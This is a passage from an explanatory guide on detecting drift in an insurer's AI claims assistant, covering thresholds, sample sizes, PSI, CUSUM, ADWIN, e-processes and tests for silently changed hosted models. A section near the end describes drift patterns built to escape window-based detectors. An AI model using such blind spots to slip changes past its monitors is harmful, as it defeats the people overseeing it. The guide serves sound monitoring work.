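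The instructions have to stay exactly the same across the runs used to measure noise. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports that a judge model re-run with identical settings gave the same judgement on 93 to 97 per cent of items, with a kappa of at least 0.90. Rewording its instructions without changing their meaning lowered kappa to about 0.7. Replacing the label names with neutral codes, while keeping the definitions, lowered it to below 0.6. Rewording the instructions changes the system, so counting the effects as noise would make the threshold far too loose.

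### How many runs are enough

*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) proposes a standard protocol for asking a model the same question repeatedly and recording which brands it recommends. The paper reanalyses five studies with about 190,000 observations and 5 to 40 runs per question. Its first version prescribed fixed numbers of runs, such as 15 to 20 for rigorous work. The corrected version withdraws those numbers because they were based on figures from a synthetic data generator in the analysis code.

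The corrected protocol starts with a pilot of about ten runs per question. These give two variances, V_r between runs of the same question and V_q between questions. The reliability of an average over n runs is

G = V_q / (V_q + V_r/n),

so a reliability of 0.80 requires n = 4V_r/V_q runs. When Żatuchin's group put 250 different questions to three models, V_r was 0.080 and V_q was 0.414 (on a logarithmic scale of the number of brands named), so one run was enough. For five versions of one question about gifts, the estimate was 56 runs, and the data were compatible with anything from 19 runs to no finite number.

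This reliability measures how well the averages distinguish between questions. Detecting a change in the answer to a single question takes more runs. In Żatuchin's simulations, comparing five runs with another five detected a large difference only 15 to 19 per cent of the time, and detecting it 80 per cent of the time took 15 to 25 runs on each side. All five studies come from Żatuchin's group, and an affiliated company sells a product that uses the protocol. But the reliability formula was also accurate on three datasets from other teams, where 37 of 39 predictions were within 0.05 of the observed value.

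### False alarms, power and sample size

The false alarm rate is the chance that a comparison crosses the threshold when nothing has drifted. Power is the chance that it crosses the threshold when drift of a given size has occurred. That size should be the smallest change worth detecting, which people have to choose because statistics can't determine how many wrongful refusals an insurer should tolerate.

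In the 200-case replay, an alarm set at 27 or more changed recommendations has a false alarm rate of about 4 per cent. If an update has reversed the assistant's usual answer on ten cases, the insurer should expect about 27 changes, so the alarm will sound only about 55 per cent of the time. If it has reversed 20 cases, the alarm will sound about 98 per cent of the time. With five runs per case for both the baseline and the replay, the insurer could set the alarm at three or more cases whose majority answer has changed. The false alarm rate would be about 1 per cent, and the alarm would almost certainly detect ten reversals. This takes five times as many runs, and it works only if there are few cases on which the assistant is about equally likely to give either answer.

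For live claims, the number needed in each period to detect a change in a share from p₁ to p₂ is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 7.85 corresponds to a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and a power of 80 per cent. If the refusal rate rises from 10 to 14 per cent, the insurer needs about 1,030 claims in each period. It needs about 3,840 for a rise to 12 per cent and 14,750 for a rise to 11 per cent. An insurer with 50,000 claims a year can therefore detect a two-point rise by comparing one month with another, but for a one-point rise it has to compare periods of about three and a half months.

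Using the same cases before and after an update makes a comparison more sensitive if the analysis accounts for the pairing. Suppose accuracy on 200 reference cases falls from 90 to 85 per cent. The usual 95 per cent intervals, roughly 86 to 94 and 80 to 90, overlap, so a manager might call it a tie. *Pinned and Still Unstable* warns that comparing separate intervals in this way produces too many ties. If 12 right answers became wrong and only two wrong ones became right, chance would produce a split that uneven only about 1.3 per cent of the time.

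Many organisations don't seem to measure this uncertainty. A participant in the workshops Rao and colleagues drew on said recording it was "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

### Clear changes and important ones

A statistically clear change may be too small to matter. If an update makes the assistant round every payment to the nearest £5, most recommended amounts will change, far more than chance could explain, but no claimant will gain or lose more than £2.50.

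A change can be important without being statistically significant. Suppose the assistant recommended refusing none of eight house-fire claims last quarter and three of eight this quarter. Three refusals spread at random over the sixteen claims would all fall in the same quarter about one time in five, so no ordinary test would flag the change. But three families may be about to lose the money to rebuild their homes. Someone should read those three files the same day rather than wait for more claims, because reading them will show sooner whether the refusals are justified.

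### The customary PSI cut-offs

By convention, credit analysts treat a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as a reason to investigate, and above 0.25 as a sign that the model may need rebuilding. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these cut-offs to a 1994 book on credit scoring by E. M. Lewis, and object that they ignore sample size and any defined amount of change. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, similarly criticized the use of the cut-offs without reference to error rates, and set out to supply the missing statistics.

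Under the chi-squared approximation from the previous section, PSI would exceed the following values 5 per cent of the time when nothing has drifted.

| Cases in each period | 3 categories | 10 categories |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0034 |

With ten categories and 100 cases in each period, PSI exceeds 0.25 about one time in five and 0.1 about five times in six, even when nothing has changed. In large samples, the same cut-offs are too high. In *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, du Pisanie and Visagie (2020) simulated a million samples without drift at each of four sizes, from 1,000 to 1,000,000 cases, and none reached a PSI of 0.1.

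In the earlier claims example, refusals rose from 10 to 14 per cent and the PSI was 0.021. With 5,000 claims in each period, chance alone would produce a PSI that high less than once in a hundred billion times. Under the customary thresholds, this change still counts as "stable", even though the assistant recommended 200 more refusals.

A fixed cut-off is useful in large samples, where even tiny shifts can be too large to be chance. A bank with a million borrowers doesn't want an alarm for every one of them, and 0.1 works there as a judgement about how much change matters. But nobody derived 0.1 from the consequences of a change, and it is far too lenient for the insurer, because refusals can double while the measure stays below it.

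The result also depends on how analysts draw the categories. In an example from du Pisanie and Visagie, ten risk groups each held 10 per cent of borrowers and now hold 5 and 15 per cent alternately. The PSI is 0.275, which the convention treats as a large change. If the analysts merge neighbouring groups in pairs, each merged group holds 20 per cent, as it did before, and the PSI is zero.

In a small portfolio, one person can change the label. Potgieter and colleagues used a portfolio of 50 borrowers in five groups as one of their test cases. When one borrower moves from the smallest group to the next, the PSI rises from 0.227 to 0.310 and the label changes from "investigate" to "rebuild".

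Repeated queries to a language model often produce even smaller samples. Żatuchin split sets of ten answers, collected within 36 minutes, into early and late halves. The median PSI was 0.63, though a separate drift test flagged none of the 15 sets. Żatuchin now recommends at least 20 answers in each half, but that is still too few for the usual cut-offs, because with five categories and 20 answers in each half, PSI would average about 0.4 by chance.

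### Thresholds from costs

Another option is to choose the threshold that minimizes the cost of mistakes. Suppose the insurer replays its 200 cases every month, and in one month out of 20 an unannounced change has reversed the usual answer on ten of them. A needless review costs £4,000 in handlers' time. The table gives the average monthly cost of mistakes for two assumed costs of a missed drift.

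| Alarm at | False alarm rate | Drift missed | Average cost if a miss costs £10,000 | Average cost if a miss costs £100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 changes | 20% | 13% | £830 | £1,410 |
| 27 changes | 4% | 45% | £380 | £2,400 |
| 31 changes | 0.5% | 80% | £420 | £4,020 |

For example, if a missed drift costs £10,000, the cost in the first row is 0.95 × 0.20 × £4,000 + 0.05 × 0.13 × £10,000, or about £830. The middle threshold is the best of the three in that case. If a missed drift costs £100,000, the insurer should accept a false alarm in one of every five months without drift, because the conventional 5 per cent false alarm rate would cost more.

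The inputs are guesses, particularly how often drift occurs, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Writing them down still makes the insurer state how much worse it thinks a missed drift is than a wasted week. The calculation should also include costs to claimants, even where the insurer doesn't bear them.

### Warning and action

If the insurer can only do nothing or switch the assistant off, a single threshold has to both catch drift and avoid needless shutdowns. With two levels, the insurer could have someone read the changed claims when there are 23, and stop using the new version when there are 31. The warning level can be sensitive because a false warning only means that someone reads a few claims unnecessarily, while the action level is strict enough to prevent most needless shutdowns.

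Potgieter and colleagues give this traffic-light system a statistical basis. The organisation names a tolerable shift δ, the most any category's share may differ from the baseline, and a larger shift Mδ that it must not overlook. It then sets two error rates separately: the chance of a red light when the shift is no more than δ, and the chance of a green light when the shift has reached Mδ. In their examples, these are 5 and 10 per cent, and M is 2. Because the test is for changes larger than the organisation can accept, a large sample doesn't by itself turn a trivial change into an alarm.

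But their recommended way of choosing δ partly defeats this purpose, because they set it at a fixed multiple of the sampling error, so the "tolerable" shift shrinks as the number of cases grows. In one of their tests, with 10,000 cases spread over 20 categories, the light is red although no category's share has moved by more than 0.72 percentage points. The insurer would do better to decide first what rise in refusals it can tolerate, say one percentage point, and then work out how many claims it needs to test for a rise of that size.

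### Limits for each stratum

Since totals can hide a serious loss in one group, each stratum needs its own limit. But the more limits the insurer checks, the more false alarms it gets. With six independent strata and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 per cent. With 20 strata it is 64 per cent. (Checking the same limit every month adds to the problem in a similar way.)

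The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of tests, so six strata get 0.83 per cent each. In a stratum of 30 cases with a noise floor of 9.5 per cent, this raises the alarm threshold from seven changed recommendations to eight. If an update has reversed six of the 30 usual answers, the chance of detecting the change falls from about 77 to 55 per cent.

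The insurer can divide the 5 per cent unequally. It could allow 2.5 per cent for house fires and 0.5 per cent for each of the other five strata, which makes the alarm most sensitive for house fires, where a mistake does the most harm. For failures the insurer will not accept at all, such as a refusal under a repealed exclusion, correcting for multiple tests makes no sense, and a single confirmed case should be enough to act on.

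### The range of human disagreement

It's hard to say what score an AI system should reach when reviewers often disagree. Netflix bases the threshold on the reviewers themselves. Its system writes short explanations of why it recommends a film or series, and a judge model decides which are good enough to show. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company checks that judge.

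Every week during the company's online experiments, at least three people rated each of about 300 explanations, and the majority view counted as correct. The researchers scored the judge and each rater against that majority on three measures, such as the share of bad explanations they rejected. On every measure, the judge had to satisfy

judge's score ≥ raters' average − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores.

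A score below this limit would trigger an alert and a revision of the judge's instructions, which a person must approve. The company applied the same rule separately to newly added titles, where the researchers expected problems to appear first. When tuning the judge, they weighted the rejection of bad explanations three times as heavily as the other two measures, because viewers see the bad explanations the judge accepts, while a good one it rejects is only rewritten or dropped.

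The limit adjusts to the difficulty of the sample. If three raters catch 90, 86 and 82 per cent of the bad explanations, their average is 86 and the standard deviation is 4. The limit is two standard deviations below the average, so the judge has to catch at least 78 per cent. In a harder week the raters might catch 88, 78 and 68 per cent, which gives an average of 78, a standard deviation of 10 and a limit of 58. A fixed limit of 78 would raise an alarm that week about a judge that caught 77 per cent, one point below the human average.

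But careless raters lower the limit just as difficult cases do. If the insurer copied this rule and hired less experienced reviewers, their disagreements would widen the range, and its assistant could get worse without triggering an alarm. A standard deviation based on only three people is also very uncertain, so the limit may jump from week to week by chance. Each rater's own vote also counts towards the majority, which inflates the human scores and makes the limit somewhat stricter than it looks. An insurer could keep the adjustable limit but add a fixed minimum, and investigate whenever its reviewers disagree more than they used to.

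The judge stayed within the range in every weekly sample of a five-week experiment, so no alert occurred. This is encouraging about the judge but provides little evidence that the alarm works, because it has never had a real drift to detect. The weekly reviews did find faults that the agreement scores could miss, such as comparisons between two stand-up comedy shows with the same labels but from very different cultural settings. Netflix's experts rewrote the rating guidelines when such problems recurred.

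## Watching for drift over time

A threshold that limits false alarms in one comparison no longer does so when the insurer repeats the comparison every week. If 52 weekly tests are independent and each has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year without drift is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93 per cent.

The insurer could divide the 5 per cent by 52, as it does for strata, and allow each test about 0.1 per cent. But each test would be much less sensitive, and the protection would end after a year. Testing more often makes false alarms more likely. If the insurer re-runs an ordinary 5 per cent test on all its data after every new claim, the test will almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found that a common rolling test, repeated at every observation, raised false alarms on 75 per cent of data streams in which nothing changed.

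Continuous monitoring therefore needs different measures of error. The review *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) names two: the average run length (the average number of cases before a false alarm) and the average detection delay. For an insurer with 50,000 claims a year, an average run length of 10,000 claims means about five false alarms a year. They won't be evenly spaced, and about one run in ten will end within 1,000 claims.

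### Control charts

A control chart plots one number for each period, such as the weekly refusal rate, and raises an alarm when the number falls outside fixed limits. The usual limits are three standard errors on either side of the baseline rate p:

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 1,000 claims a week and a baseline refusal rate of 10 per cent, the control chart's limits are about 7.2 and 12.8 per cent. Chance alone would take the rate outside them roughly once in 370 weeks. If the underlying rate jumps to 14 per cent, there is about an 85 per cent chance that the first week's figure will be above the upper limit.

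The chart is much worse at detecting small changes. If refusals rise to 11 per cent, the chance of an alarm is only about 3 per cent a week, so detection takes more than seven months on average. The chart treats each week separately, so ten slightly high weeks in a row will not trigger an alarm unless one of them is high enough to do so by itself.

The calculation also assumes that claims are independent and that the ordinary refusal rate is constant. One storm can bring in hundreds of similar claims, and the assistant may refuse most of them for the same reason. Weekly rates will then vary more than the formula allows. The insurer should draw the chart for a past year before relying on it, and widen the limits if ordinary weeks keep crossing them.

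### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", adds up small pieces of evidence from one case to the next. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. To use it, the insurer has to state the ordinary rate and the changed rate it wants to detect. Each case then adds the logarithm of how much more likely its result is under the changed rate than under the ordinary one, and the sum never goes below zero:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₙ)/p₀(xₙ))).

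Suppose the insurer wants to detect a rise in refusals from 10 to 14 per cent. Each refusal adds ln(0.14/0.10) = ln(1.4), or 0.336. Each claim that isn't refused adds ln(0.86/0.90), or −0.045, so it takes seven or eight of them to cancel out one refusal.

While the refusal rate is 10 per cent, the sum falls by an average of 0.0073 per claim and keeps returning to zero. Without the floor at zero, a quiet year would leave it so far down that a new rise in refusals would take months to show. When the rate reaches 14 per cent, the average step becomes

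0.14 × 0.336 − 0.86 × 0.045 ≈ 0.0080,

and the sum starts to climb.

The insurer sets the alarm at ln(10,000), or 9.21. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) proves that an alarm level of ln(1/α) keeps the average run length at 1/α or more, which here means at least 10,000 claims. Dividing 9.21 by 0.0080 gives a detection delay of roughly 1,150 claims, or a little over a week.

No method could do much better with the same information. The average step after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which measures how easily data can distinguish the two rates. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) sets out the classical result that, when γ is large, a detector with an average run of at least γ needs a delay of at least about ln(γ)/D, and that CUSUM reaches this limit. The paper is about detecting where a language model starts to make things up in a generated text,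 and it estimates D at about 3.5 per token (a word or part of a word). At that rate, three tokens would be enough to reach 9.21. The insurer needs over a thousand claims because refusals are common even without drift, so each one is weak evidence.

Raising the alarm level reduces false alarms with little added delay in detecting drift. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the average run before a false alarm grows exponentially with the alarm level, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. Making the guaranteed run ten times longer adds about 290 claims to the delay.

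Shin and colleagues note that the guarantee can also be very conservative. If claims are independent and the ordinary refusal rate is exactly 10 per cent, the actual average run in this example is about 1.6 million claims, or more than 30 years. An alarm level of about 4.2 would reduce that to 10,000 claims and cut the delay to around 420, but it depends on those assumptions. The guarantee for ln(10,000) is safer because it requires only that each claim's chance of refusal, given the earlier claims, is at most 10 per cent.

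CUSUM works best for the change it was designed to detect. If refusals rise only to 12 per cent, the average step is almost zero, and the sum takes about 5,000 claims to reach the alarm level. The insurer can run a second sum for smaller rises and a third for falls. A sum designed for a rise to 11 per cent would detect it after about 17,000 claims, or 17 weeks, roughly half the time the control chart takes.

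### Page–Hinkley and ADWIN

The Page–Hinkley test is related to CUSUM and estimates the ordinary level from the data. According to the documentation for the software library Menelaus, the test updates a running mean with each new value, adds the value's difference from the mean to a running sum, and compares the sum with its lowest or highest point so far. It raises an alarm if the gap exceeds a threshold and there have been enough observations. A small slack, δ, keeps minor differences from building up.

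The running mean is a problem because it follows the drift, which a frozen mean avoids. The CapyMOA library uses a default slack of 0.005 and a default threshold of 50. Suppose the insurer enters 1 for each refusal and 0 for every other claim, and refusals rise from 10 to 14 per cent. If there were 10,000 claims before the rise, the expected sum reaches 50 after about 1,550 more. If there were only 1,000, the mean catches up so fast that the expected sum peaks at 48 and then falls, so detection depends on chance. These figures leave out the library's forgetting factor, which gradually reduces the weight of old values.

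The threshold does not directly correspond to an error rate, so users have to calibrate it on data without drift. According to Menelaus, the test is also designed for a Gaussian signal, meaning values that follow a bell curve. Refusals coded as 0 and 1 do not follow one. Calibration may not be enough. In Li's experiments, a calibrated Page–Hinkley test stayed within its false-alarm limit but detected one real change, a new model version that graded more leniently, only 8 per cent of the time.

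ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", also avoids the need to choose a comparison period. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed keeping a window of recent values and adjusting its length to the data. After a new value arrives, the method considers ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a limit, it reports a change and drops the oldest data. Otherwise the window keeps growing. In the practical version, the limit for parts of n₀ and n₁ values is

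ε = √((2/m) × σ² × ln(2n/δ)) + (2/(3m)) × ln(2n/δ),

where n = n₀ + n₁, 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁, σ² is the variance of the values in the window, and δ is now the tolerated error rate.

If the refusal rate rises to 14 per cent after 10,000 claims at 10 per cent, ADWIN with δ = 0.05 needs about 2,500 claims at the new rate before the difference is expected to cross the limit. That is more than twice CUSUM's delay, but ADWIN doesn't need the ordinary rate or the size of the change as inputs. It assumes that the values are independent and lie within a known range.

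*skmultiflow.drift_detection.ADWIN*, the documentation for scikit-multiflow's Python version of ADWIN, uses 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one as input. This requires finding out promptly whether each prediction was correct, but an insurer can instead enter whether each claim was refused. The insurer should also record each time ADWIN drops older claims, because the new refusal rate then becomes the baseline and ADWIN will raise no further alarm about that rate, however harmful it is.

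### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

An e-process can be pictured as the money of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis at fair odds. The gambler starts with £1 and can never go below zero. If the hypothesis is true, no betting strategy and no rule for when to stop can make the expected amount more than £1. Formally, an e-process is a sequence of non-negative values E₁, E₂, … such that

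E[E_τ] ≤ 1

for every stopping rule τ, as long as the hypothesis is true. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the value ever reaches 1/α to at most α. The insurer can look after every claim and reject the hypothesis when the gambler has £20, and its chance of ever doing so wrongly is at most 5 per cent.

The CUSUM example already contains such a bet. The hypothesis is that no more than 10 per cent of claims are refused. Each refusal multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4, and each other claim multiplies it by 0.86/0.90. At a refusal rate of exactly 10 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.10 × 1.4 + 0.90 × (0.86/0.90) = 1, so the bet is fair. At 14 per cent, the money reaches £20 after about 370 claims.

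This works well for a question with a clear starting date, such as whether refusals have risen since yesterday's update, but badly for drift that may start at any time. After 10,000 claims without drift, the gambler has almost nothing left and would then need more than 9,000 claims at 14 per cent to reach £20.

The solution is to start a new bet at every claim. CUSUM is equivalent to following whichever of these bets is doing best. Adding up all the bets gives another classical method, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which never alarms later than CUSUM at the same alarm level. Shin and colleagues call both methods e-detectors and prove that setting the alarm level at 1/α keeps the average run before a false alarm at 1/α or more. E-detectors do not require cases to be independent or to come from the same distribution.

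In their example, they wanted to detect when the average points difference of a basketball team, the Cleveland Cavaliers, had risen from −1 or below to more than 1. They assumed little more than that no game would end with a difference above 80 points. The method was set to run for at least 1,000 games on average before a false alarm, and it detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team. An insurer could monitor recommended payments this way, provided the payments have a maximum.

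A monitor can also limit its chance of ever raising a false alarm. To do this, the gambler divides the initial £1 among all possible starting dates, so later bets start with less money. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that this often lengthens the detection delay, and Shin and colleagues find that the delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. For a system that runs for years, controlling the average time before a false alarm seems better, because a false alarm leads to a review and not a shutdown.

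| Method | What the insurer has to choose | What the error figures assume |
|---|---|---|
| Control chart | Ordinary rate, length of period | Independent claims and a constant ordinary rate |
| CUSUM, alarm at ln(1/α) | Ordinary rate, change to detect | Each claim's chance of refusal stays at or below the ordinary rate |
| Page–Hinkley | Slack, threshold | Future data resemble the data used to set the threshold |
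| ADWIN | Tolerated error rate | Independent values within a known range |
| E-process | A hypothesis and a way of betting against it | The hypothesis holds for every claim, given the earlier ones |

None of these assumptions concerns the cause of a change, so a correct alarm may mean only that different claims are coming in.

### When the right answers are late or missing

The insurer can monitor refusals on the day they happen, but it may not learn for months whether they were right. If appeals take three months, relying on their results adds three months to the usual delay in detecting drift. Recent refusals can also look misleadingly good because appeals against them have yet to arrive. The insurer should therefore compare claims of the same age, for example by comparing the share of January's refusals overturned within 60 days with the same share for the baseline.

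Some monitoring doesn't require knowing the right answers. The insurer can track the mix of claims, the mix of recommendations, the size of the photographs and the share of cited exclusions that were in force. But these measures won't change if only the right answers do, as when new policy wording excludes flat roofs.

A small sample of reviewed claims fills part of this gap. Suppose experienced handlers review 50 random claims a week without seeing the recommendation, and find that 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong. If the error rate doubles to 10 per cent, a CUSUM designed for that change rises by an average of about 0.0207 per reviewed claim. With the alarm threshold at ln(10,000), it detects the change after about 450 reviews, or nine weeks. Lowering the threshold to ln(1,000) shortens this to less than seven weeks, but guarantees an average of only 1,000 reviews, or 20 weeks, before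 a false alarm.

The insurer can get more from the same reviews by combining them with a cheap judge model that scores every claim. The combined estimate, known as prediction-powered inference, is

(average cheap score on all claims) + (average of reviewer's score − cheap score on the sample).

If the cheap judge rates 96 per cent of recommendations as sound, but reviewers' marks on a random sample average four points lower than its own, the estimate is 92 per cent. The more closely the cheap judge tracks the reviewers, the less these differences vary and the fewer reviews the insurer needs.

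Li tested a monitor of this kind on partly simulated data, with a more expensive AI judge in place of the human reviewers. It detected a drop in quality at 21 to 43 per cent of the cost of using the expensive judge on every answer. But a version that pooled all topics never detected a mild drop confined to one topic, even when the expensive judge scored 30 per cent of the answers. The cheap judge couldn't detect the fault, and good answers on other topics diluted the evidence from the expensive judge's sample. A version with a separate e-process for each topic did detect the drop at the same sampling rates, though not in every run.

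### Testing whether a hosted model has changed

An insurer that rents its model can test the model directly, without waiting for claims or outcomes. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison of two samples of text. The tester sends the same prompts to the model now and to a reference, such as the model at an earlier date, and collects several answers to each. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

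(average similarity within sample 1) + (average similarity within sample 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples).

If nothing has changed, answers from different samples should be as similar as answers from the same sample, so the difference between the two levels of similarity should be close to zero. To see how large a difference chance can produce, the tester can shuffle the answers between the samples many times and recalculate it each time.

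With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent across the alterations tried, which included compressing the model and adding a hidden watermark to its text. It was much weaker at detecting a switch to a 16-bit number format. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test to audit 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar. They found that 11 of the services differed from the versions Meta had released. One service's answers were about as far from the original model's as those of a different model.

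But running such a test every hour would be expensive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used the probabilities that some suppliers return with each token. They sent the single letter "x", asked for one token, and compared the average log probabilities at two dates. These figures fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, so the method needs repeated requests and a statistical test.

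Three methods were compared on small, deliberate changes to open models. Each method's score is the chance that it gives a changed model a higher value than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Score | Yearly cost of hourly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

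It is unclear whether the method outperforms the algebra questions, since the confidence intervals overlap, but it costs far less. It could detect a single step of further training.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Their alarm rule, which resembled a very cautious control chart, compared neighbouring windows of 24 hourly samples. The difference had to be large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. No supplier confirmed any particular change. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two suppliers didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one said it made changes regularly.

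Only 23 per cent of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* works without them by using the border inputs described earlier, on which a model's possible outputs are nearly tied. The tester tries short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce different answers. A tiny change to the model will often break the tie, so that only one of the answers still appears. Using five such prompts, the method scored 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. In 23 days of daily tests on 53 services, it found eight lasting changes. One supplier's public change log confirmed that one of these came from redirecting requests for a Mistral model to a larger model.

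Other methods require more access. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs a local copy of the authentic model, so it can't be used on most large commercial models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to companies that resell access to well-known models, and found that one reseller's GPT-5 gave answers statistically different from the official version's. It warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts used.

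An alarm from one of these tests gives the insurer good reason to replay the reference set the same day. It isn't evidence that the advice has changed, because a harmless change of hardware can also trigger it. A clean result doesn't rule out a change in the advice, because a test that sends the letter "x" to the supplier's bare model won't detect an edit to the assistant's instructions or a replaced policy document.

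### Drift that detectors miss

Most drift detectors compare two windows of data, so they miss changes that leave both windows with the same average. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) identifies these changes for three common designs, assuming the current window has a fixed length.

| What the current window is compared with | Drift that escapes |
|---|---|
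| The window just before it | Any pattern that repeats exactly once per window |
| A fixed initial period | A pattern that repeats once per window and has the same average as the initial period |
| All earlier data | Changes within the initial period, if everything afterwards stays at that period's average |

Suppose a supplier switches to a cheaper model every weekend, and the assistant refuses more claims on those days. Once this has become routine, each week looks like the last, so a detector that compares whole weeks will miss it. The hourly tests by Chauvin and colleagues compare neighbouring 24-hour windows, so they could similarly miss a supplier that switches models every evening, even though the paper mentions lighter models at peak times as a possible reason for testing.

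Hinder and colleagues built data streams to exploit these weaknesses, and the results matched the theory in all but one case. The test found no significant change in a repeating pattern when the reference period was 100 observations, but easily detected the same pattern when it was 150. More data alone would not have helped in the first case, because the averages were equal.

Combining detectors helps, since drift then goes unnoticed only if every detector misses it. The insurer could compare both days and weeks, or use windows whose lengths don't match the working week. Windows that match the week can also be useful. In a water network, one-day windows raised alarms at weekends, when people use water differently, while one-week windows mainly detected the leak the researchers were looking for.

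The choice of metric can also leave drift undetected. Hinder and colleagues note that testing each feature separately ignores changes in how features relate to each other. The insurer might see as many large claims and as many rented flats as before, even though most of the large claims now come from rented flats.

In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) studied gradual drift in simulated walking robots. A model predicted each robot's next state, and three families of detectors monitored the prediction errors for growth while Hong distorted the robot's speed readings. The detectors missed steadily increasing distortion below a fairly sharp threshold and caught it quickly above that threshold. None of them detected distortion that swung back and forth, at any strength tested. One type of robot often fell over before any detector raised an alarm.

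The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. At the same setting, the steady distortion grew for up to 700 steps and became as much as 700 times larger than the peak of the oscillating one. Robots are also very different from insurance claims. But the oscillating result agrees with the theory for windows in that changes in opposite directions can cancel out before a detector registers them.

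Hong also tried CUSUM, and it raised false alarms in over 95 per cent of cases without drift. Hong attributes this to the method's assumption that ordinary noise is steady, since the robots' prediction errors varied even when nobody had distorted the readings. The insurer would have the same problem if refusals rose to 12 per cent every winter. The sum designed to detect a rise from 10 to 14 per cent would then raise a false alarm after about five weeks. One remedy is to give each type of claim its own ordinary rate. If the assistant normally refuses 15 per cent of storm claims and 8 per cent of others, the sum can compare each claim with the rate for its type, so a stormy month will no longer look like drift.

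### Two rolling baselines at a retailer

A system at the US retailer Target shows how an organisation might combine comparisons. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge model that scores samples of the company's product recommendations from 1 to 10 every four hours. Because the judge or the recommendations might change without notice, the team added two checks for each type of recommendation.

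The first check compares the latest run with the average of the past seven days, or about 42 runs. It issues a warning if the mean score falls by 1.5 points or the share of recommendations that score badly rises by 15 percentage points. It issues a critical alert if the fall reaches 2.5 points or the rise reaches 25 percentage points. A sudden 2-point rise in the mean also triggers an alert, because a data fault is more likely than a sudden improvement. The second check looks for gradual decline by comparing the seven-day average with the 30-day average. It issues a warning at 1 point or 10 percentage points and a critical alert at 2 points or 20 percentage points.

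Nesen and colleagues say that operators chose these limits by judgement, and that nobody has yet measured the false alarm rate or detection delay. The wider system has found two confirmed faults in more than six months of use, but the paper doesn't credit either to the drift checks.

Both baselines are rolling, so a slow enough decline won't trigger an alert. During a steady decline, the seven-day average reflects the score about 3.5 days ago and the 30-day average reflects the score about 15 days ago, so the gap between them equals 11.5 days of decline. If the score falls by two points a month, the gap settles at about 0.77 points, below the one-point warning limit, and the score could drop from 8 to 4 in two months without an alert. The team intends the checks to be used alongside regular re-scoring of a fixed set of items, but re-scoring mainly reveals changes in the judge. Also comparing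 the seven-day average with a frozen baseline, using the same limit, would produce a warning in less than three weeks.

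## Finding what moved and revising the baseline

An alarm shows that a measure has moved, but not why. A rise in recommended refusals may come from a change in the claims, the assistant or both. If the alarm came from a quality score, the judge model or the reviewers who gave the score may have changed. A rise in actual refusals could also come from the handlers. To separate these causes, the insurer has to vary one while holding the others fixed.

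### Four comparisons after an alarm

| Comparison | What stays fixed | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Old claims through today's system, against the stored answers | The claims | The model, instructions, documents or software changed |
| New claims through the stored old version, against its answers to old claims | The system | The claims changed, or the way they are recorded |
| Old recommendations scored again, against their old scores | The claims and the advice | The judge model or the reviewers changed |
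| Handlers' decisions then and now, after the same recommendation | The advice | The handlers changed, if the claims are alike |

The first two comparisons work best together. If recommended refusals rose from 10 per cent in spring to 14 per cent in autumn, running both versions of the assistant on both sets of claims might give these results.

| Share refused | Spring claims | Autumn claims |
|---|---|---|
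| Spring version | 10% | 12% |
| Autumn version | 11% | 14% |

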